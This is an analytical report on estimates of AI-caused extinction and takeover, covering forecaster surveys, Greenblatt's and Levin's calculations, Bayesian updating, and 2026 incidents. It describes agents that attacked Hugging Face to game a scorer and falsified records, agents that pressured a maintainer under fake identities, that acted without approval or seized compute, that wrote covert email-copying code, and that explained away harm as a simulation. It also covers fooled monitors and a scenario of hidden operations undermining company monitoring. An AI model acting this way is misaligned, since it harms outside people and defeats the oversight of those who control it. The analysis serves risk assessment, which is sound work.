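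The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked about extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. EA Crux Project's *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk* puts the superforecasters' estimate for extinction caused by AI at 0.38%. Kauk notes that the experts' estimates were about ten times higher. Hadshar explains that participants discussed their forecasts in stages and had incentives to be accurate. But superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and nobody knows whether their skill extends to 2100. They also gave these answers before the release of GPT-4.

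The experts knew more about the subject, but people who expect a danger are more likely to study it. This selection effect is strongest among people who work full-time on existential risk. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in that field gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. They interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and another would not count it as disempowerment if people deliberately handed power to successors who shared many of their values.

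The leaders' opinions aren't fully independent either. Mother Jones reports that the AI safety community's premises remain hotly contested and calls the community a small world, so agreement among its members is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

Researchers elsewhere are just as divided. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a survey in which the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk between 60% and 80%. Others thought it was low, and some said too little was known to estimate it.

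### Different events with the same 10%

In September 2026 several well-known researchers estimated the chance of extinction itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that he personally saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade, but that the risk from current models was low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that nobody knew how to estimate the risk, but that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

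Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano's warning that month of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Despite the headline, his warning does not estimate the likelihood of extinction.

News reports can also change a forecast's deadline. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* says "this decade", but Hubinger wrote "within the next decade". This moves the deadline from about 2036 to about 2030.

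| Estimate | Event | Time limit | Who could still be alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers' median, 10% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Possibly billions of people |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts' median, 10% if AI progress is rapid | More than a tenth of people die within five years | 2100 | Up to nine in ten people |
| Hubinger, more than 10% | Extinction | About 2036 | Nobody |

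Hubinger's estimate is by far the most pessimistic of the three. He puts the risk at 10% over ten years, or about 1% a year, which would add up to about 54% by 2100 if the rate stayed the same. He may expect the danger to pass sooner, but his estimate for the whole period to 2100 must still be at least 10%.

Optimists quoted by the Los Angeles Times reply that earlier fears, such as overpopulation and the Y2K computer bug, didn't come true because people noticed the problems and fixed them. That record is a reason to lower estimates of extinction risk if people can see AI's failures in time to correct them, but it is less relevant if a machine hides its aims until people can no longer stop it.

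### What polls and language models add

Public polls show how worried people are, but they don't measure the risk. In a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults, 17% called it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about a much smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, their median estimate of its probability was only 35%, compared with 62% among experts. The two results are hard to reconcile, since almost anything that destroyed humanity would also kill at least 50 people.

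Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, and their median answer was also 10%. The middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers gave. But their agreement adds no independent evidence, because the models learned from texts that include published expert surveys. Kauk concludes that they are probably repeating what people have written.

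### Greenblatt's estimate after a takeover

In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates how likely extinction would be if misaligned machines took over. He defines extinction as the takeover causing every human to die within 300 years, and counts people who chose to be uploaded as alive. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

His calculation starts with industrial growth, which he thinks would kill everyone if machines had no motive to prevent it. He gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive, because they cared slightly about people or expected someone else to reward them for sparing people. He then allows a 20% chance that this motive would not be enough, for example because the machines were impatient or locked in a race:

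0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68, or about 70%

He also gives a 30% chance that machines would care about people a great deal, which lowers the 20% to about 15% and raises the result to 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%. Because some machines might not want rapid growth, he raises this to roughly a 75% chance that industry would spare most people. In the remaining 25% of cases a high fraction of people die, and he assigns 15 of those 25 percentage points to extinction.

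Greenblatt doesn't explain that last split, but there is a simple way to arrive at it. In 15% of cases, machines would have no motive to spare anyone, and everyone would die. In about another 10%, their motive would be too weak to save most people but strong enough to leave some survivors.

He adds a 4% chance that machines cause extinction because they have aims directed against people, and another 5% for extinction during the takeover itself, in worlds where industry doesn't cause it. With the 15% for industry, these add up to 24%, or to about 22% if the causes are independent (1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95). He rounds the total to about 25%.

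Many people could die even if humanity survived. Greenblatt estimates that about 35% of people would die in the worlds without extinction, which gives:

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

This figure is an average over scenarios in which everyone dies and scenarios in which almost nobody does, so it is not a prediction that half of humanity will die.

### If machines are less likely to care

One reader of Greenblatt's notes agrees with the structure of the argument but sees no more than a 10–15% chance that the machine would have even a small motive to keep humans alive. The reader gives about a 1% chance that this motive would come from the machine's own preferences, 1% that it would come from bargains with humans elsewhere who kept control of their machines, and 5–10% that it would come from trade with aliens.

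The reader's main reason is that the estimate assumes a takeover has happened. If developers could make machines care about people in the right way, there would probably be no takeover, so a takeover is evidence that they failed and that the machines don't care. This is a good argument about caring that developers intended, but it applies less to the accidental kindness Christiano has in mind, which could exist in a machine whose other aims had gone badly wrong.

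The calculation can be repeated by supposing that machines with no motive to spare people always cause extinction, and that the 4% and 5% stay the same:

| Chance of at least a small motive | Industry kills everyone | Extinction from any of the three causes |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 15% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% | 54% |
| 15% (the reader's upper figure) | 85% | 86% |
| 10% | 90% | 91% |

The last two rows may be slightly too high, because some machines without a motive to spare people might not want to expand. Greenblatt thinks this makes little difference, because those machines' other activities could also kill people. Nearly all of the disagreement between 25% and 90% therefore comes from one input that nobody has been able to measure.

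### Levin's all-or-nothing forecast

Levin expects AI disasters to cause either relatively few deaths or extinction, and compares them to airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody, about half of the deadly ones kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill around half of the passengers. He also expects defences to fail all at once. Armies, hospitals and power grids may keep losses low for a while, but people would be far more vulnerable after those systems collapsed.

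He gives a 29% chance that humans go extinct or that only a tiny remnant survives in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures cover all futures, including those without a takeover. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89% of people to die, while Greenblatt expects 50%.

The 89% seems to depend on which outcomes count as takeovers. If only the first two groups do, and half of humanity dies on average in the middle group, the result is:

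(29 + 0.5 × 8) / (29 + 8) ≈ 89%

This leaves out takeovers that kill hardly anyone, which Greenblatt would include. If 13 of the remaining 63 percentage points were such takeovers (an invented figure), the expected share of deaths would fall to 66% (33 / 50). Levin's 29% includes worlds with a few survivors, so it can't be read as the chance of extinction.

The comparison with aircraft is least convincing for a machine that can choose whom to spare. A crash can't stop halfway, but a machine could build shelters for some people and leave the rest to die. Human conquests have also stopped short of extinction, as in the Americas, which lost about 90% of their population. Levin could reply that those conquerors never had the power to kill everyone.

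### From a takeover to extinction

Suppose the chance of a takeover by 2100 is 30% (an invented figure). Multiplying it by the chance of extinction given a takeover yields very different totals:

- at Greenblatt's 25%, the chance of extinction is 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5%
- at 90%, close to the result with the reader's figures, it is 0.30 × 0.90 = 27%

The chance that AI takes over and people survive is 22.5% with Greenblatt's figure and only 3% with the higher one. Yet if two people who held these views thought only a takeover could cause extinction or disempowerment, both could answer 30% when AI Impacts asked about the two outcomes together, and the survey wouldn't show how much they disagreed about people's chances of survival.

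The totals also use Greenblatt's time limit, so they count extinction as late as 2400 if a takeover happens in 2100. Neither total is therefore the chance of extinction by 2100. Both would be higher if they included extinction without a takeover.

Greenblatt thinks the difference between a 10% and a 90% chance of extinction given a takeover should rarely change what people do, because a takeover would be very bad in either case. Halving the probability of a takeover from 30% to 15% would cut the risk of losing power by 15 percentage points whichever figure is right. But it would reduce the chance of extinction by 3.75 points at the lower figure and 13.5 points at the higher one. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing deaths would have reason to care about that difference.

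### How much weight the numbers can bear

These probabilities are judgments, not rates calculated from past takeovers. AI Impacts calls its results rough estimates, but argues that policy already depends on guesses about the future, so it is better to ask well-informed people than to leave those guesses unstated. The survey also shows that some people who work in AI take extinction seriously, but a government can't use it to determine whether the true risk is 2% or 20%.

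Small changes in how researchers ask for a probability can greatly change the answers. AI Impacts cites an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute in which people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

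AI Impacts doubts its own respondents meant such tiny chances, because someone who did would probably have entered 0% or 1% rather than 5%. It also notes that researchers have observed the effect only once. Still, the experiment is a reason to distrust small differences between surveys with different wording.

Waiting for the outcome won't do much to show which forecasts were better. Nobody will be left to compare them if people go extinct, and survival may be only weak evidence for one forecast over another. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and another gives 20%. The first then gives survival a 99% chance and the second gives it 80%, so survival would favour the first forecast by a ratio of only 1.24 to 1.

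## What observations would change the odds

What AI systems do now can support one view about human survival over another, even though nobody can repeat the arrival of superior machines and count how often people survive. People who expect different outcomes also expect different things to happen beforehand. An observation supports the view under which it was more likely, and its strength as evidence is the ratio of its probabilities under the two views.

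### How a finding moves the odds

Suppose researchers test whether a model protects a stranger's data when doing so makes its task harder. They think it will do so with probability 0.8 if AI systems care about people and 0.4 if they don't (invented figures). The *likelihood ratio* is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, and:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If the model protects the data, someone who gave even odds that AI systems care about people moves to 2 to 1, or from 50% to 67%. Someone who started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, moves to 2 to 9, or 18%. These two people can agree about what the test means and still disagree about how likely AI systems are to care about people.

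A caring model fails the test with probability 0.2 and an uncaring one with probability 0.6, so a failure would cut the odds that the model cares from even to 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. If a result is equally likely on both views, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however alarming or reassuring the result looks.

Ten independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would turn even odds into 1,024 to 1. But if the ten tests behind them share a flaw, together they may shift the odds little more than one finding would. The best-known incidents of 2026 all happened during cybersecurity exercises, so they are far from independent.

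A finding about one step also changes the total by fewer percentage points than it changes that step. In the invented example from the start of this report, an 80% chance of overtaking, a 25% chance of takeover and a 50% chance that everyone then dies gave a 10% chance of extinction. An incident with a ratio of 2 in favour of takeover would raise the 25% (odds of 1 to 3) to 40% (2 to 3), and the total to 16%. The 50% would stay the same unless the incident also showed how machines treat people. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the whole pathway.

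Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that the two sides disagree mostly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about present facts. Both sides may therefore agree that an incident happened without either changing its mind. The most useful observations are those the two sides would have assigned different probabilities in advance, such as whether developers fix one kind of failure before the next appears.

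### The evidence for each link

| Observation | Link it bears on | Which way it points | Where it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Overtaking | A larger speed-up means earlier overtaking and less time to fix faults | Clear at Anthropic, weaker elsewhere |
| Agents take actions nobody authorised | Takeover | More of them make takeover likelier | Common in tests, with several serious incidents |
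| Models protect third parties when nobody is watching | Takeover, and death after a takeover | Lasting concern favours survival | A few agents held back, but most carried on |
| Researchers repair misaligned models | Takeover, and death after a takeover | Repairs that last favour survival | Successful on known faults in present models |
| People can read models' reasoning | Takeover | Readable, honest reasoning makes takeover easier to prevent | Useful, but incomplete and sometimes misleading |
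| People keep their share of income and decisions | Gradual disempowerment | A falling share makes it likelier | Income share fairly steady, delegation growing |
| Machines spare people who have no power | Death after a takeover | Could point either way | Hardly any evidence |

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on a test of hacking skill. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 began exchanging messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. The attackers reached some of Hugging Face's private data before the company shut them out on 13 July.

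The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. Its designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks had no solution by the permitted route. The agents had found another way to get correct answers, but believed that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI was not actually using a scorer that checked for cheating.

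Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this unwanted contact or manipulation. But such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

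Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier. She thinks that within six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such an operation could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until it controlled the development of later systems. She doubts that people will get another warning this clear.

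A reader of her essay suggests a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and that communicating and hiding information helped them. This fits most of METR's findings, including that agents tried to falsify records to fool the scorer and rarely reasoned about deceiving people. It doesn't easily explain why some agents risked failing their own task to help others, although OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some situations.

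The simpler explanation is only partly reassuring, because the argument for power-seeking doesn't require machines to want power for its own sake. Thorstad had objected that an agent with other values would refrain from seizing power, just as he would refrain from robbing a bank. But these agents broke into a company, which is somewhat like robbing a bank, and some of them had said it was wrong. That weakens his objection, though breaking into a company is still far from disempowering humanity.

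The agents also showed little of the strategic skill that a takeover would need. When Hugging Face cut off their access, one took it for a temporary fault and decided to wait. But most of the agents had stopped running a day earlier, for reasons METR couldn't determine, so nobody knows how far the attack would have gone if they had kept running.

### The British tests and later findings

Later in July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in its own tests had targeted real people and organisations. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

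Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and reused what an earlier agent had left behind.

On the milder reading, AISI's choices produced much of this behaviour. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. It had also not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, as the legal news service Out-Law points out. Some tasks wrongly appeared to have no permitted solution. Yet AISI had never told an agent to deceive anyone, and agents sometimes acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty tasks can't be the whole explanation.

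Out-Law also reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to advertise powerful products. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that AISI, a government institute, discovered the activity and published its own mistakes.

Ordinary overreach by AI agents seems to be common. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found agents exceeding their users' authority in 19.2% of thousands of test runs. It also describes an agent that deleted a user's email after being told to wait for approval, apparently because the instruction had dropped out of its working memory. The 19.2% figure is weak evidence about takeover because it doesn't separate agents that forget a rule, which need better memory, from agents that remember the rule and break it, which need different aims.

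On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI thinks the behaviour may have come from training models to resist hidden instructions, but isn't sure. If so, an attempt to make the model safer created a new fault. But the agent did no harm, and OpenAI found the behaviour.

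The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the newspaper's summit that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a large part of the company's own computing infrastructure, and called such events a significant loss of control. A United Nations scientific panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The 2026 incidents differ by this standard. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alarm, while OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside the company only on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. OpenAI has since deactivated the main model involved. People therefore regained control in both cases, as optimists such as LeCun would expect, but the systems were barely trying to hide from them.

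### Concern for people outside the task

A model that cared about people would hesitate to harm strangers even when it expected no penalty. Anthropic has assessed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during exercises they had been told were simulated. The exercises had been connected to the internet by mistake, so the models' behaviour offers some evidence about whether they care about strangers.

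The models behaved very differently:

- Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. It kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite strong signs that they were real, and in later experiments it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.
- Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack it. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this.
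- An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real. When researchers reran it from earlier points, it usually carried on.

In July Anthropic said that the models attacked because they believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue, and that they were reckless. A kind interpretation is that the models have some concern for real people, since all three became less willing to attack once the facts were clear enough. But if a model can argue that concern away so easily, a harsher interpretation is that it would protect nobody. The harsher interpretation seems more important for survival, because a superintelligence would be better than Mythos 5 at finding excuses.

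Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. This suggests that training can reduce such behaviour even as models become more capable. But the newer models caused harm only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that would avoid harming real people from one that would say the same of a real setting and cause harm there too.

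### Whether researchers can repair misaligned models

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, working as an automated researcher, had found ways to reduce all ten alignment failures it tackled, such as deception and flattery, without making the models less capable. The best methods also worked on tests Claude hadn't seen and models up to 4.7 times larger than those Claude had practised on (4.5 times in Anthropic's technical paper).

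On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for human researchers. If a model had been honest in 60% of tests (an invented figure), the automated method would raise this to 94% and the human one to 68%:

0.60 + 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.94

This is some of the best recent evidence that alignment could keep pace with capabilities. If machines can do much of the alignment research, then faster progress in machine intelligence would also speed up the search for fixes. MIRI's argument that developers can't reliably give machines the intended aims would look weaker if those fixes kept working on ever larger models.

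The less hopeful reading is that Claude repaired faults researchers could already test for. The more dangerous faults are those nobody has thought to test for, and Anthropic's checks before release did not detect what Mythos 5 would do. A higher score could also mean that a model has learned what the tests reward. The step to a model 4.7 times larger is also modest compared with the step to a superintelligence.

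Repairing single models may not be enough either. In a separate study, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents. A developer that tested each agent alone could miss this. It could also miss the motive of helping other agents, which METR found among some of the Hugging Face attackers.

### Reading the machines' reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people can read it. Investigators learned from this reasoning that the Hugging Face agents were interested in the scorer. If the written reasoning stayed clear and honest as models improved, a machine would find it hard to plan a takeover unnoticed. If it became unreadable, people would lose one of their best sources of evidence about the models' motives.

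The agents' reasoning is already hard to follow in places. METR found that excerpts from the incident made little sense without a lot of context. Many consist of clipped fragments and names the agents had made up. This doesn't necessarily mean the agents were hiding anything, since people also write notes that only they can understand.

Honest-looking reasoning can mislead too. One of Anthropic's automated monitors accepted Mythos 5's repeated claim that it was in a simulation, and would have missed the incident. The model's internal activity gave weak evidence that it was sometimes less sure than it claimed. Models also don't always write down everything that affects their choices. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their written reasoning. That should help, since rewarding or punishing what a model writes could teach it to write something other than its actual reasoning.

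### People's share of income and decisions

A long fall in the share of income that goes to workers would be early evidence of gradual disempowerment. In the United States that share has stayed near 60% for over a century, but this is only weak evidence against future disempowerment, because someone who expects it in the 2030s would also expect the share to look fairly normal in 2026.

Decisions may shift earlier than income, but they are harder to count. For example, the transcripts in METR's own inquiry were so long that its three investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and produced over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators caught errors and suspected that the agents were too charitable, but they still had to defer to them to a substantial extent.

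This could be a sensible use of a tool, since people chose the questions, checked samples and wrote the conclusions. But a gradual loss of control would also look like this at the start, when people rely on judgements they no longer have time to check. Two useful indicators would be how often people overrule an AI system's advice and whether they can still do the work when the system is switched off.

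### What tests can't show

A model that notices a test may behave well only because it is being tested. In the example with the stranger's data, suppose a caring model protects the data with probability 0.8, while an uncaring model does so with probability 0.4 when it doesn't notice the test and 0.8 when it does. If the uncaring model notices half the time, its overall probability is 0.6 and the likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1.33. If it always notices, the ratio is 1 and a pass gives no evidence about whether the model cares.

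Conversely, a model may mistake a real situation for a test and do harm that it would otherwise avoid. AISI still can't say how far its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers, so asking a model what it believed may not settle the question.

How often researchers find models misbehaving depends heavily on where they look. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious as the four already known, yet Mythos 5 did severe harm in most runs of the simulated exercise. The transcript search is closer to everyday use, but the exercise may be more relevant to survival, because a machine that could take over would also be in an unusual situation with a great deal to gain.

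Present systems may also be poor guides to superintelligent ones. Developers will probably have changed their training methods by then, and a machine that designs its own successors might give them different aims. Still, misbehaviour by clumsy systems is useful as evidence because they do little to hide it. As machines become better at concealment, good behaviour will be weaker evidence of good aims, since a caring machine and a patient, hostile one would both behave well while people could still stop them. Even Cotra's six-month forecast will be hard to check, because people would not notice a hidden operation that succeeded.

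### Links with hardly any evidence

No AI system has yet had power over people who couldn't reward it, punish it or switch it off, so nobody has observed how one would treat them. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at 25%, while his reader's figures imply roughly 90%. The two estimates differ mainly in their assumptions about this treatment, which none of the incidents of 2026 directly tests.

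There is no direct evidence about whether a slight preference for human survival would last while a machine redesigned itself, whether rival machines would agree to divide up people's property, or whether aliens would pay for living humans. RAND's warning signs are easier to observe. Machines have shown deception in real incidents, but none can yet keep power plants running without people.

Researchers could look for indirect evidence in how AI systems treat anyone weaker than themselves, such as animals, less capable models or users who can't complain. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, some agents sought out others that had little of their computing budget left and urged them to join experiments that could end their runs. METR quotes one of these recruiters telling an agent that it had nothing to lose, because it could no longer score, while its sacrifice would help hundreds. This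 could be a sensible way to choose volunteers with little at stake, and the recruiters did ask. But a machine that reasoned the same way about people might conclude that it could sacrifice those who were no longer useful for something it valued more.
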